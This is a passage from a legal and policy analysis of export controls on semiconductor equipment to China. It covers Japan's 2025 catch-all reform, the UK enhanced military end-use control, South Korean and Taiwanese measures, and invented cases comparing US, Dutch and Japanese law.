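Both controls sort destinations into three groups. Group A consists of 27 trusted countries, including the United States, the Netherlands, Germany and South Korea. A second group consists of ten places under a United Nations arms embargo, such as North Korea and Libya. All other destinations are "general countries", including Taiwan, Singapore and, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, China.

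Before the reform, the conventional weapons catch-all was weak for exports to general countries because exporters needed a licence only if METI notified them. A Japanese company could legally sell an unlisted milling machine to a Chinese factory that it knew would use the machine to make artillery shells, as long as METI had sent no notice.

The war in Ukraine made this hard to defend. After the invasion, it emerged that Russia had used Japanese machine tools and electronic components to produce conventional weapons, METI told exporters in November 2025. A government advisory committee had recommended a reform in April 2024. According to CISTEC's summary, one reason was that Japan did not require a licence when an exporter knew an item would be used for conventional weapons in a country under no embargo, as allied governments sometimes do.

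The committee also found the old system unfair. Careful companies that asked METI about doubtful orders could receive a notice requiring them to apply for a licence, while competitors that never asked could keep exporting. This was enough of a problem in practice that the committee cited it as a reason to change the rules. The EU's inform trigger has the same flaw in theory.

### Which goods an exporter must check

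The reform divides row 16 into specified goods, which METI considers especially likely to end up in weapons, and everything else. The conditions for conventional weapons now depend on both the goods and the destination:

| Destination | Before the reform, all row 16 goods | Now, specified goods | Now, other row 16 goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | No control | Notice | Notice |
| Under a UN arms embargo | End use, notice | End use, end user, notice | End use, end user, notice |
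| General countries, including China | Notice | End use, end user, notice | Notice |

An exporter to China therefore has to find out first whether its product is a specified good. Article 14-2 of METI's goods ordinance settles this with the customs codes that companies already put on their shipping papers. METI's *補完的輸出規制の見直しについて* (2025), a set of slides on the reform, gives the codes:

| Specified goods | Customs codes |
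|---|---|
| Machine tools | 8456 to 8461 |
| Radar, radio navigation and radio remote control | 8526.10, 8526.91, 8526.92 |
| Integrated circuits | 8542.31, 8542.32, 8542.33, 8542.39 |
| Spacecraft, launch rockets, drones and their parts | 8802.60, 8806, parts in 8807 |
| Navigation instruments | 9014.20, 9014.80 |
| Inspection equipment | 9027.50, 9030.20, 9030.32, 9030.39 |

Chipmaking equipment has its own customs heading, 8486, which is not among the codes in Article 14-2. During the public consultation, one company said it understood that the reform left out chipmaking equipment, and asked whether parts, such as the robots that move wafers inside a machine, were left out too. METI answered that exporters do not need to check the end-use and end-user conditions for products that the Article 14-2 codes do not cover, and that this applies to parts as well (CISTEC, *補完的輸出規制の見直しに関する政省令等の公布及びパブリックコメント募集結果について*,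 2025).

METI's codes for "inspection equipment" are for general instruments such as oscilloscopes and multimeters. Its list does not include 9030.82 or 9031.41, the customs codes for instruments that check wafers and chips. *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026) nevertheless says that the category includes semiconductor test and inspection equipment.

The ordinance covers integrated circuits, including ordinary ones. But CISTEC points out that when a chip is built into a larger product, the customs code of the whole product determines whether the ordinance applies. Processors that a Japanese company ships to a Chinese toolmaker are therefore specified goods if they are loose, but not if they are inside a finished etching machine.

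The reform also covers technology for designing, making or using specified goods. Integrated circuits are specified goods, but the machines that make them are not. On this wording, unlisted know-how for manufacturing chips should count as specified technology, so a Japanese engineer who gives a Chinese factory a process recipe is providing it, but one who gives the factory a repair manual for an etching machine is not. The recipe still needs no licence unless it has a link to weapons.

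### What the exporter has to know

The end-use condition for conventional weapons is met if a contract or other document the exporter has obtained shows that the goods will be used to develop, make or use weapons in row 1. It is also met if the importer, the end user or an agent of either tells the exporter so. This is narrower than the American knowledge test, because a Japanese exporter's strong suspicion does not meet the condition without such a document or statement.

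CISTEC worried that even under this standard, the companies that investigated their customers most thoroughly would run the greatest legal risk if information from a paid database could create a licence requirement. It asked METI to exclude such information. METI did not agree, citing its existing instruction that exporters must not close their eyes to inconvenient information.

The definition of a weapon is also narrow. CISTEC reads row 1 as covering only goods specially designed for military use, in line with METI's earlier guidance. If an army buys ordinary vehicles to patrol a base, the vehicles are not weapons, and parts for them have no weapons use. CISTEC also complains that row 1 is hard to interpret because it doesn't clearly include ground radar, for example. Some other military goods are in row 14, so making them does not count as making weapons for this purpose.

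The end-user condition is broader because it can apply even when the goods themselves are for something else. It is met if the contract, certain other documents or a message from the buyer's side shows that the end user will develop, make or use conventional weapons, or has done so in the past.

Two of METI's answers in the consultation make the condition even broader. Supplying parts for weapons counts as making weapons. METI also judges the end user by legal entity, so if one division of a company supplies the arms industry, a sale to its civilian division meets the condition. A Chinese chipmaker that had demonstrably supplied chips for weapons would probably meet it, even if almost all its output went into phones. If the company ran its military business through a separate subsidiary, the rest of the group would not meet it.

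Exporters asked whether it was enough that a Chinese buyer's website mentioned its military certificates. METI declined to give a general answer and told them to email about specific cases. The company that asked about wafer robots also wanted to know what to do if it knew its goods would go into chipmaking equipment but not what the equipment would be used for. METI gave it the same reply.

Even when the end-user condition holds, the exporter needs no licence if it is "clearly evident" that the goods are for something other than weapons. METI provides 20 points for judging this. For example, the exporter should have a clear explanation of the use and know where the equipment will be installed. The buyer should also have a plausible need for the equipment, unlike METI's example of a small bakery that orders several high-performance lasers. An ordinary commercial chip factory could easily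 satisfy most of these points, because it has an obvious need for the equipment and normally wants the supplier to install it.

Sales through distributors leave a gap in end-user checks. If a distributor buys goods for stock and has no particular customer yet, METI does not in principle require the exporter to check the end user. The exporter must still check the end use, and METI considers it desirable to check the distributor.

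### Notices from the ministry

Under the conventional weapons rules, chipmaking equipment outside row 7 that is going to China still needs a licence only if METI sends a notice. METI can send one for any row 16 goods, including the pump, if it sees a risk that someone will use them for weapons. The notice must be in writing, and METI grants a licence only once the concern has gone.

Japan's older catch-all for weapons of mass destruction is wider in this respect, because its end-use and end-user conditions apply to all row 16 goods for China. The Japanese definition of these weapons includes rockets and drones with a range of 300 km or more, and their components. If a supplier of unlisted etching machines reads in its contract documents that a Chinese customer has made components for such drones, it must apply for a licence unless the machine is clearly for something else. Article 4 of the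 EU regulation has no equivalent, since its test depends only on what the exported item is for.

### Exports through trusted countries

Until October 2025, neither catch-all applied to exports to Group A countries. METI cites press reports that Russia had obtained some Japanese weapons parts through these countries. Even if METI had learned of such a shipment in advance, it could not have required a licence if the goods were unlisted.

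METI can now send a notice if it believes that goods bound for a Group A country may be diverted to a country of concern. The exporter has no duty to check the end use or end user itself. The power comes from the second paragraph of Article 48, which allows the government to extend licensing to other destinations to enforce the main requirement. According to CISTEC, the government had never before issued the cabinet order needed to use it. Violations carry a maximum of five years in prison or a fine of ¥10 million, compared with seven years or ¥20 million for direct exports.

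The advisory committee wanted METI to treat these notices as a last resort and to share its information with the other country's authorities first. That could help with chip exports too, for instance if a Chinese buyer ordered Japanese parts through a South Korean trading company. But the notice must concern the development, production or use of weapons, so METI couldn't issue one merely because the parts were going to an advanced-node fab.

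### The End User List

METI publishes an End User List of foreign organisations that it suspects of involvement with weapons. Since 9 October 2025 the list has had 835 entries from 15 countries and regions, 87 more than before, according to METI's *Review of the End User List Providing Information on Foreign Entities* (2025). The list originally covered only weapons of mass destruction and missiles, and the 2025 revision added organisations of concern for conventional weapons. Hamamoto found no further revision as of 6 November 2026.

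When a buyer is on METI's End User List, the exporter must apply for a licence unless the goods are clearly for something other than weapons. METI states that the list is "not an embargo list". Under the American Entity List, by contrast, an exporter can't avoid the licence requirement by showing that an order is for civilian use.

METI's announcement gives no breakdown by industry and names no Chinese chipmakers. The effect of a listing on chipmaking equipment would depend on the reason for the listing. If METI listed a Chinese chipmaker only because of conventional weapons, the listing would affect sales of integrated circuits and machine tools to the company, but it would not require a licence for unlisted etching machines or pumps, because these are not specified goods. A listing for weapons of mass destruction would affect all row 16 goods.

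Japan bans exports to some Chinese companies under its sanctions over the war in Ukraine. By September 2025 it had prohibited exports to 56 military-related organisations outside Russia and Belarus, 31 of them in China. The government can therefore block all exports to a named Chinese buyer, though it imposed these bans to stop supplies from reaching Russia.

### The list of chipmaking equipment

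In July 2023, half a year after its understanding with the United States and the Netherlands, Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to row 7. Hamamoto groups them by production step:

| Production step | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 | Tools that deposit cobalt, tungsten or ruthenium |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion machines, EUV pellicles and equipment that makes them |
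| Cleaning | 3 | Tools that remove impurities in a vacuum |
| Etching | 3 | Tools for three-dimensional chip structures |
| Heat treatment | 1 | Tools that remove voids from thin films |
| Inspection | 1 | Tools that inspect EUV masks |

The list covers much more than lithography. Press reports described the equipment as necessary for logic chips at the 10 to 14 nm generation and below. The ordinance refers only to the machines' technical features, so a listed tool needs a licence even if the factory makes older chips.

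Like the Dutch list, it applies to every destination and does not name China. Exporters can use bulk licences, which cover many shipments under simpler procedures, for 42 countries and regions: the other Wassenaar members except Russia, plus Taiwan and Singapore. China is among the roughly 160 others, for which each export needs its own licence. METI refuses a licence if it is concerned about military diversion, so it considers weapons here too, but only after the machine's specifications have created the licence requirement.

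METI made this change in less than four months. It opened the public consultation on 31 March 2023, issued the amended ordinance on 23 May and brought it into force on 23 July. It didn't wait for consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the economy minister at the time said the measure complemented it.

The government has extended row 7 twice since then. In May 2025 it added items for next-generation chips and quantum computing, including mask-writing tools and nanoimprint lithography, which presses a pattern onto the wafer with a mould. Since February 2026 the row has also covered modules and equipment containing field-programmable logic devices, chips that the buyer can reconfigure. Japan already controlled some of these chips on their own, but exporters could avoid the control by building them into a larger product. Exporters can still avoid the catch-all this way for ordinary integrated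 circuits.

On 19 October 2026 METI opened another set of amendments for comment, with a deadline of 18 November. Hamamoto gives the example of a row 7 entry in which "sampling oscilloscope" would become "real-time oscilloscope". As of early November, METI had set no date for the changes, and the three catch-all conditions in force were the same as in October 2025.

### How close this is to the American control

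The reform has made Japan's catch-all stricter than the EU's for some sales to China. If a Japanese company knows that a Chinese customer will put its unlisted processors into tanks, it needs a licence. A Dutch company in the same position doesn't have to report the sale under the Dutch reading of the 1989 embargo.

The reform barely narrowed the gap between Japanese and US controls on sales to chip factories. A Japanese company may know that the unlisted pump it is selling will go to a 7 nm production line in Shanghai. The US rule requires a licence because of what the factory makes. Japan requires one only if the sale is linked to weapons, and for conventional weapons only if METI sends a notice.

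METI could narrow the gap by adding heading 8486 to the specified goods. Japanese toolmakers would then have to check whether their Chinese customers had supplied the arms industry, and the broad definition of an end user might cover several large chipmakers. But the exporter could still avoid needing a licence by showing that the machine was clearly for commercial chips, which is true of most sales.

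To match section 744.23, Japan would have to add a new end use, the production of advanced chips, to the Export Trade Control Order. The Act probably allows this, since Article 48 refers to international peace and security and lets the cabinet decide which exports endanger it. The required link to weapons is in the cabinet order and the ordinances under it. METI's *外国為替令等（補完的輸出規制等）の改正の概要について* (2025) shows that the government made the whole 2025 reform with one cabinet order, seven ministerial ordinances and various notices, without amending the Act. It would be harder for the EU to change its common catch-all.

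An exporter could object that commercial chip production is too remote from peace and security to justify a ban on selling pumps. The government could reply that it already restricts 23 types of chipmaking equipment under the same article. But a control on everything a factory buys would be harder to defend than one on specialised machines, and METI would have to explain why it had dropped its promise to limit the burden on exporters.

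The advisory committee's 2024 report leaves unclear whether Japan wants to go that far. It called for an open-minded review of how well traditional non-proliferation controls still work, with fundamental changes if necessary. But it also recommended allowing bulk licences for some ordinary parts that chip factories use, including pressure gauges and filtration devices, to make them easier to export.

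## Other designs in the United Kingdom, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan's 2025 reform kept its catch-all controls tied to weapons. The United Kingdom had loosened that tie in 2022, when it put China on its list of arms-embargoed destinations and extended its military catch-all to civilian goods going to organisations that work for a foreign army. South Korea and Taiwan still tie their catch-alls to weapons, but each has other laws that cover some of the same exports.

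### The United Kingdom: the user instead of the weapon

The UK kept the catch-all from the EU's 2009 dual-use regulation when it left the EU. Its older military control therefore covers much the same uses as Article 4 does now, such as making items on the military list in an embargoed country. An exporter aware of such a use must contact the Export Control Joint Unit, the British licensing authority.

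In the United Kingdom, *The Export Control (Amendment) Order 2022* added what officials call the enhanced military end-use control. It applies to unlisted goods, software and technology that are or may be intended, even in part, for a "relevant entity". The term covers the armed forces, paramilitaries, police, security services and intelligence services of an embargoed country, and anyone who helps to procure, research, develop, produce or use dual-use items on their behalf or at their direction.

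Despite its name, the British military end-use control is an end-user control. A pump for a barracks' water supply, which Article 4 does not cover, can need a licence under the British order because the army will use it. According to the UK government's guidance for exporters, *Military end-use controls*, officials use the control only if they judge that the export could have a serious consequence, such as internal repression or a threat to national security. The guidance also exempts medical goods for civilians and ordinary consumer goods.

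The same order moved China, Hong Kong and Macau onto the British list of embargoed destinations. The UK government's *NTE 2022/17* (2022), a notice to exporters, explained that this did not change the scope of the partial arms embargo on China. Ministers could therefore apply the catch-all to China without banning any more weapons or deciding whether the 1989 declaration was legally binding. A Dutch minister can't make the same change to Article 4, because the EU regulation itself defines an arms embargo.

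### What the British change did

The UK government refused 433 individual licences in 2022, up from 254 in 2021, according to its *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2022* (2023). A British official named Pratt said that refusals for China had more than doubled in 2022, "largely" because of the updated control, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UK Seeing Increase in China-Related Export License Denials, Official Says* (2023). Cooley's *UK Government Unveils 2024 Export Control Trends* (2025) reports that most refusals in 2024 were also for China. The order's explanatory note had predicted no significant impact on business.

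The UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) breaks down refusals by reason. The figures cover all destinations, and one refusal can have several reasons:

| Reason for refusal | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced military end-use control | 447 | 296 | 194 |
| Arms embargoes, including the older military catch-all | 39 | 53 | 74 |
| Catch-all for weapons of mass destruction | 77 | 33 | 34 |

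The UK had to add China to its embargo list for either military control to apply to it. But the older catch-all, which defines military use narrowly, can account for at most 39 refusals in 2023, while the enhanced control accounts for 447. If the EU resolved its doubt about the embargo without changing Article 4's definition of military use, it should expect a number of refusals closer to 39.

The annual report does not explain why refusals under the enhanced control have fallen by more than half since 2023. Exporters may have stopped applying for licences they expected to be refused, or officials may have become more selective. The UK still issued 622 standard licences for permanent exports to China in 2025, more than for any other country except the United States, according to the UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026).

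### Whether it covers a Chinese chip factory

The guidance lists semiconductor design and manufacturing equipment among the items that officials most often bring under the enhanced control. This is rare public confirmation that an ally has used a catch-all to require licences for unlisted chip equipment. The UK government bases the list on licensing data since 2022 but does not give the number of cases or break them down by country. China is the most likely buyer, because few of the other 16 embargoed destinations have much of a chip industry.

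Suppose the firm with the corrosion-resistant pump is British, and a Chinese chipmaker orders the pump for a line that makes AI processors. If the chipmaker also develops chips for the Chinese army under contract, it is a relevant entity, and officials can require a licence for the pump even though the line is commercial. In a similar example from the guidance, a university laboratory orders analytical equipment for harmless research. Officials can still require a licence if other teams at the university do military research and might use the equipment.

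The control doesn't apply to a chipmaker with no military work, however advanced its chips are. A harder case is a factory that sells standard processors to a distributor, which sells some of them to an arms maker. The factory is probably not producing them "on behalf" of the army. American officials would point to military-civil fusion, but a national strategy is weak evidence that a particular factory works at the direction of the armed forces.

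The enhanced control has an inform trigger but no knowledge trigger. A British exporter that knows its customer works for the Chinese army can legally ship until officials write to it, although the guidance suggests that it ask for advice and consider applying for a licence. Officials usually send the letter after the exporter has applied for a licence or customs has stopped the goods. Once an exporter has received the letter, it needs a licence to send the same items to the same user, even if it withdraws its application. This creates the same unfairness to careful companies that Japan's advisory committee complained about.

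Exporters can't easily avoid the control by shipping through another country, because the control depends on who will use the goods, not on where they go first. In one of the guidance's examples, a distributor in a non-embargoed country could install British survey equipment on an embargoed country's naval ship.

Servicing is a larger gap, because the 2022 order covers exports of goods and electronic transfers of software and technology but doesn't mention services. Officials could require a licence for spare parts or a software update, but apparently not for an engineer's repair work. The UK does license technical assistance connected with weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 it refused two applications and granted none.

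In 2022 the licensing authority completed 62 percent of standard applications within 20 working days, down from 69 percent the year before, and it named the enhanced control as one of several causes. Exporters rarely overturn a refusal. In 2025 officials upheld the refusal in 87 of the 91 appeals they decided, which covered refusals of all kinds. These are internal appeals to a senior official who did not make the original decision, so they don't show how a court would rule on the control.

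The government seems satisfied with the design. A review that ended in 2025 concluded that the system was "agile and effective" at managing risks from emerging technologies and recommended more guidance for the exporters most affected.

### South Korea: smaller groups and core technologies

South Korea calls its catch-all licence a situational licence. Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025), a legal guide, describes it as covering items that are not normally classed as strategic but might be diverted to weapons of mass destruction. On that description, the pump needs no licence if it is going to a commercial chip factory.

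But the government has used the licence very broadly against Russia. The number of items that need one for Russia rose from 57 in 2022 to 1,402, according to the law firm Hwawoo. The trade ministry added 682 items in February 2024. An exporter of one of these items doesn't have to work out whether the Russian buyer makes weapons, so the requirement works much like an ordinary control list for a single destination.

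The ministry could perhaps do the same for China, but there is little sign that it intends to. A proposed official form described by BKL, another law firm, would have exporters of catch-all items choose from five destinations: Iran, Syria, Pakistan, Russia and Belarus. If a link to weapons could justify controls on 1,402 items for Russia, it might also justify controls on chip equipment for China, so the obstacle looks more political than legal.

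South Korea also amended Article 19 of its Foreign Trade Act, with effect from 21 August 2024, as 김 and 류 note in a study of South Korean trade security law. The article had tied the list of strategic items to the multilateral regimes, including Wassenaar. It now also recognises "multilateral export control cooperation equivalent thereto", according to Asia Business Daily's *'Jeollyakmuljam Gwalliwon → Muyeok Anbo Gwalliwon' Change*. South Korea can therefore adopt a control that it has agreed with, say, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, even if Russia blocks it at Wassenaar.

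The scope of the new power is less certain. Kim, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Sanctions 2025*, report that a July 2024 change to the decree under the act gave the government a basis for "unilateral" controls independent of the regimes. That sounds broader than the act, which still refers to cooperation with others. Kim and colleagues also report that the government had not yet designated any items on this basis, so as of 2025 it had not used the power for chips. South Korea designated 21 more advanced-industry items and technologies in February 2025, but the existing regimes already covered them.

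Either way, the power works by adding items to a control list. Seoul could use it to control a type of etching machine, but not whatever an advanced-node fab orders.

South Korea also has a separate law against leaks of industrial technology, which requires no link to weapons. The government uses it to designate "national core technologies", whose leakage abroad could harm national security and the economy, according to asialaw. Before an amendment in July 2024, there were 75 in 13 fields, including semiconductors. A company needs approval to transfer a core technology abroad if it developed the technology with state research funds. It must report transfers of other core technologies, and the government can stop those that would seriously harm national security.

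In December 2024 the National Assembly strengthened the law. Authorities can now require a company to have its technology officially assessed, and companies found to hold core technology must register, according to Chambers' *Amendments to Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology*.

This law could stop a South Korean chipmaker from giving a Chinese factory its process for making memory chips, but it would not stop a toolmaker from selling the factory a pump or an ordinary machine. The law is meant to protect South Korean companies' technological lead, and doing so sometimes also serves the American aim of holding back Chinese production. It does not serve that aim when a South Korean toolmaker can sell equipment to China without giving away anything secret.

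### Taiwan: named equipment and named buyers

Taiwan is not a member of Wassenaar, but it requires licenses to export what it calls strategic high-tech commodities. Its catch-all applies to unlisted goods that may contribute to weapons proliferation, so it does not cover an ordinary sale to a commercial chip factory.

Taiwan has a special rule for exports of 12 categories of wafer-making equipment to China. The rule applies based on the type of equipment and the destination, so officials don't have to show that a factory supplies the army. It also names China, which the Dutch government avoids doing in its own controls. But the rule covers only listed equipment, and the list doesn't include the pump.

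Taiwan can also restrict named buyers. In June 2025 it added 601 organisations to its entity list, including SMIC and Huawei, a Chinese technology company that designs AI chips. The economics ministry cited national security for both additions, according to Focus Taiwan (2025). The update brought the list to 10,844 entities and individuals, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). Officials said they drew mainly on the lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries. Taiwan can therefore follow an American listing without making its own technical finding about what a Chinese factory produces.

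Taiwan's official reasons also included preventing weapons proliferation, so in principle it still ties its controls to weapons. But once a firm is on the list, an exporter doesn't have to connect each order to a weapon.

Accounts differ on which goods the listing covers. MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025), which summarises the official statement, says that exporters need a permit for "controlled items". AP's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to export control list* (2025) says they need one before selling "goods" to the two companies. On AP's wording, a Taiwanese company would need a permit to sell SMIC the pump, even for a plant that makes older chips, whereas on MLex's it would need one only if the pump were a controlled item. The narrower reading is more likely, because MLex is closer to the official text and Digital Policy Alert's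 *Ministry of Economic Affairs updated strategic high technology goods export entity management* also refers to exporters of strategic high-technology goods.

TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025) reported that the listing had little immediate impact on local technology firms, which had already pulled back from the two companies.

### Three ways past the weapons link

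| Measure | What can create the licence requirement | Does it cover the unlisted pump for an advanced-node fab in China? |
|---|---|---|
| UK enhanced control | A government notice that the user belongs to, or works for, the armed forces or security services | Yes, if the chipmaker does such work and officials inform the exporter |
| South Korea, Article 19 | A list entry agreed with a smaller group of countries | No |
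| South Korea, core technologies | The transfer of a designated technology | No |
| Taiwan, China rule | One of 12 categories of equipment going to China | No |
| Taiwan, entity list | A listed buyer | Probably not, though AP's wording would cover sales to SMIC |

Britain's control on unlisted goods is the closest to the American one, because officials need evidence only about the customer, not about what a particular item will help to make. It still requires a military or security connection, which section 744.23 of the US rules does not. South Korea and Taiwan can act without evidence of military use, but mostly against technologies, equipment or buyers they have identified in advance.

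None of the three requires an exporter to seek a licence simply because it knows that a factory produces advanced chips. To cover every such factory in China, British officials would have to find a military or security connection for each one and then write to its suppliers, including any that had never applied for a licence.

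## Four exports tested under US, Dutch and Japanese law

The four invented cases below compare these laws by having an American, a Dutch and a Japanese company each try to make the same sale. In the first three, the customer is a Chinese-owned factory in Shanghai that makes 7 nm logic chips, and the exporter knows this. In the fourth, the customer is a Chinese company that builds chipmaking equipment. Initially, nobody has evidence that either customer works for the military, and neither is on a list of restricted firms.

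### Case 1: an immersion lithography machine

American companies don't make immersion lithography machines, so suppose a chipmaker in Oregon wants to sell the factory a used one. The machine is under US jurisdiction because it is in the United States. The seller needs a licence under section 744.23 because it knows the factory makes advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers the level of technology, the customer, the exporter's compliance plans and existing contracts, but it would almost certainly refuse the licence.

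If ASML sells the machine from the Netherlands, the licence requirement depends on the machine's specifications. Annex I covers the newer immersion models and the Dutch list covers the older ones, so ASML would have to apply even if the factory made chips for washing machines. Officials consider what the factory makes only when they decide on the application. They would probably refuse, although they don't start from a presumption of denial, because the government listed these machines for the advanced chips they can make. If a licence is granted, Dutch customs can attach conditions and revoke it if the exporter breaks them, according to Mayer Brown's *The Netherlands Publishes New Export Control Rules for Production Equipment for Semiconductors* (2023).

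Dutch licensing decisions are hard to check from outside. Nieuwsuur reported that ASML delivered a DUV machine to a quantum research academy in Shenzhen in 2024. In November 2025 the programme asked the foreign ministry why it had licensed the machine, but the ministry would not discuss individual companies. Nieuwsuur assumed that every DUV machine needs a licence, but the Dutch control list leaves out dry ones, so the delivery doesn't prove that the government approved a controlled machine.

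A Japanese seller such as Nikon would also need a licence because of the machine's specifications, but its chances of getting one are harder to predict. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, the CSIS survey of allied export control powers (Allen and Goldston, 2025), cites Reuters as reporting, when Japan's equipment list took effect in July 2023, that the government would not presume denial.

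### Case 2: an unlisted spare part

The factory orders a replacement for a broken corrosion-resistant pump. An American supplier needs a licence because it knows that the factory makes advanced chips. But the bureau would probably review the application case by case instead of presuming denial, because Dutch and Japanese companies can sell an equivalent pump. If the factory belonged to a "footnote 5" firm, the firm's Entity List entry would apply instead, because section 744.23 excludes sales to those firms from its rules on chip factories.

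A Dutch supplier can ship the pump without a licence. The pump fits many kinds of machine, so it isn't a specially designed part under the Dutch list, and making commercial chips is not one of the uses in Article 4. A Japanese supplier can ship it too. The pump is in row 16 but is not a specified good, so under the conventional-weapons controls only a notice from METI could create a licence requirement.

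The Dutch foreign ministry defended this result to Nieuwsuur, saying that some essential parts of a lithography machine remain uncontrolled because buyers can easily get them elsewhere, so a control would not be effective. This is a good argument against the Netherlands controlling such parts alone. It would be weaker if Germany, Japan and the United States also controlled them, though China's own suppliers could still fill many orders.

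The ministry was answering questions about ASML's reported sale to a Chinese military research institute. According to Techzine, the institute's brochures describe it as housing China's only national laboratory for military computer chips. The China specialist Sanne van der Lugt objected in Bits&Chips that the reporters never established what the parts were or which systems they were for. Those details matter for judging the harm but don't change the legal position.

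### Case 3: an engineer's visit

An engineer flies to Shanghai to realign a lithography machine that a factory there already owns. The engineer brings no parts or software and gives the factory no confidential information.

Under the bureau's 2022 notice to US persons, an engineer working for an American company needs a US licence even if the machine is foreign-made.

A Dutch engineer probably needs no licence. Article 8 of the EU regulation controls technical assistance only if it is linked to weapons, and the Dutch law on strategic services is no broader on this point. A decree in the Staatsblad (2021), the Dutch official gazette, ties that law's definition of "military end use" to Article 4 of the regulation. The law's explanatory memorandum, published by the Tweede Kamer, refers to a June 2000 EU agreement that required governments to control technical assistance for weapons of mass destruction.

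The Dutch foreign ministry has not said clearly whether servicing listed chip equipment requires a licence. In October 2025 it told the television programme Nieuwsuur that exports for the maintenance of such equipment had needed a licence since 2023. The programme then asked for a yes or no on whether any company must get a licence to service the equipment, and whether officials enforce this. The ministry replied only that its earlier answer still stood. That answer referred to exports, and an engineer's work alone may not count as an export.

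Few engineers can repair such a machine without confidential procedures or diagnostic software. Sending these from the Netherlands for a listed machine requires a licence, so the gap is narrower than it first appears.

Japan also controls the export of technology, so a repair that transfers no technology needs no licence. Allen and Goldston found that the allies they studied control services only when those services are for weapons.

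### Case 4: a subsystem for a Chinese toolmaker

A Chinese toolmaker orders a robot that moves wafers inside an etching machine. The robot is on no Dutch, Japanese or EU list.

An American supplier needs a licence if the robot fits any entry on the US control list, even a low-level one, because section 744.23 covers listed items for making chip equipment in China. For sales of unlisted robots, which the section does not cover, the United States relies on the Entity List, which includes large Chinese toolmakers such as Naura.

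Dutch and Japanese suppliers can ship the robot. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the US Commerce Department, predicted this gap in February 2023 in Senate testimony quoted by Allen and Goldston. He said the deal with the Netherlands and Japan would include no controls on making chip equipment in China or on the work of Dutch or Japanese citizens at advanced factories there.

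| Export | Law | What triggers a licence requirement | What the exporter must know | Who must act | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machine | US | End use | The factory makes advanced chips | Exporter applies | Refusal |
| | Dutch | List | The machine's specifications | Exporter applies | Probable refusal |
| | Japanese | List | The machine's specifications | Exporter applies | Case-by-case decision |
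| Spare pump | US | End use | The factory makes advanced chips | Exporter applies | Case-by-case decision |
| | Dutch | Only a weapons link | A use in weapons of mass destruction | Exporter reports it, or minister sends a notice | No licence needed |
| | Japanese | Only a weapons link | A link to weapons of mass destruction | Exporter applies, or METI sends a notice | No licence needed |
| Engineer's visit | US | End use | The factory makes advanced chips | Engineer's employer applies | Probable refusal |
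| | Dutch | Only a weapons link | A use in weapons of mass destruction | Engineer's employer reports it, or minister sends a notice | Probably no licence needed |
| | Japanese | Technology transfer or a weapons link | Whether the visit passes on controlled technology | Engineer's employer applies | No licence needed |
| Toolmaker's robot | US | End use, for listed items only | The buyer will use it to make chip equipment | Exporter applies | Depends on the US list |
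| | Dutch | Only a weapons link | A use in weapons of mass destruction | Exporter reports it, or minister sends a notice | No licence needed |
| | Japanese | Only a weapons link | A link to weapons of mass destruction | Exporter applies, or METI sends a notice | No licence needed |

### If the factory also works for the military

The next case is the same, except that the exporter's own government obtains reliable intelligence that the Shanghai factory makes guidance chips for the Chinese armed forces, and the exporter doesn't know this.

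The American results for the first three cases stay the same, because the licence requirement did not depend on a military customer. The fourth case doesn't change under any of the three laws unless there is also evidence about the toolmaker or where its machines will go. For the lithography machine, the intelligence gives Dutch and Japanese officials a strong reason to refuse a licence the exporter already needed.

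Whether the Dutch minister can use Article 4 to control the pump depends on the weapon the chips are used in. If they guide artillery shells, the use is conventional military, which Article 4 covers only if China is under an arms embargo. The Dutch government says China is not under an arms embargo within the meaning of the regulation. The minister could therefore have proof that the factory supplies the army and still be unable to use Article 4 to stop the pump. If the chips guide missiles that can carry nuclear warheads, the minister can require a licence without an embargo.

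The same distinction applies to the engineer's visit. Work connected with nuclear-capable missiles can need a licence under Article 8 if the lithography machine is one of the newer models in Annex I. But if the government licensed the machine's export, the exemption for necessary maintenance may still cover routine repairs.

Japan has more room to act, because METI can send the pump supplier a notice about conventional weapons even though China is under no UN embargo. The ministry would have to argue that a pump used to make guidance chips is used to make weapons, which is plausible if the factory designs those chips specially for a missile. If the missile has a range of 300 km or more, Japan's catch-all for weapons of mass destruction also applies. A supplier that learned about the missile from its contract documents would then have to apply for a license without waiting for a notice.

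### When most of the chips are civilian

If the factory processes 10,000 wafers a month and only 200 are for the armed forces, Article 4 can still cover the pump, because partial military use is enough. BAFA's *General License No. 13* has the same rule. An exporter can no longer use the license for goods once BAFA has told the exporter that the goods are even partly for a use of concern.

It matters more which wafers the pump helps to make. If it supplies chemicals to the whole factory, it is partly for the military chips. If it serves a line that makes only phone processors, the government would have to argue that supporting one part of the factory supports the rest. The British enhanced control avoids this problem because it depends on who the user is rather than, like Article 4, on what the item is for.

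Japanese law treats the civilian share differently depending on the trigger. When the exporter is responsible for assessing the buyer, it needs no licence if the goods are clearly for something other than weapons. A pump for the phone line would probably qualify. Once METI has sent a notice, the exporter has to apply for a licence regardless of its own assessment.

The government must still decide whether to grant the licence. Refusing it might stop production of all 10,000 wafers to prevent 200. The factory could also move a pump from another line to keep its military line running, so a refusal might affect mainly civilian customers.

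### The argument for stretching existing powers

Allied governments could try treating advanced chip production itself as a weapons use, as the United States did for US persons in 2022, so that they would not have to prove a military connection for each factory. They have already accepted part of this reasoning. The Dutch government cited weapons of mass destruction when it listed chipmaking equipment, and Japan listed its equipment under a law on international peace and security. If a lithography machine is dangerous because of the chips it makes, a pump that keeps it running adds to that danger.

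The inform trigger also needs no new law. Under the Dutch government's *Strategic Goods Decree* (2024), the minister can require a licence for an unlisted item by a decision based on Article 4. ASML told Nieuwsuur in 2025 that a supplier can't judge for itself which Chinese chipmakers should face controls, and a notice would address that objection.

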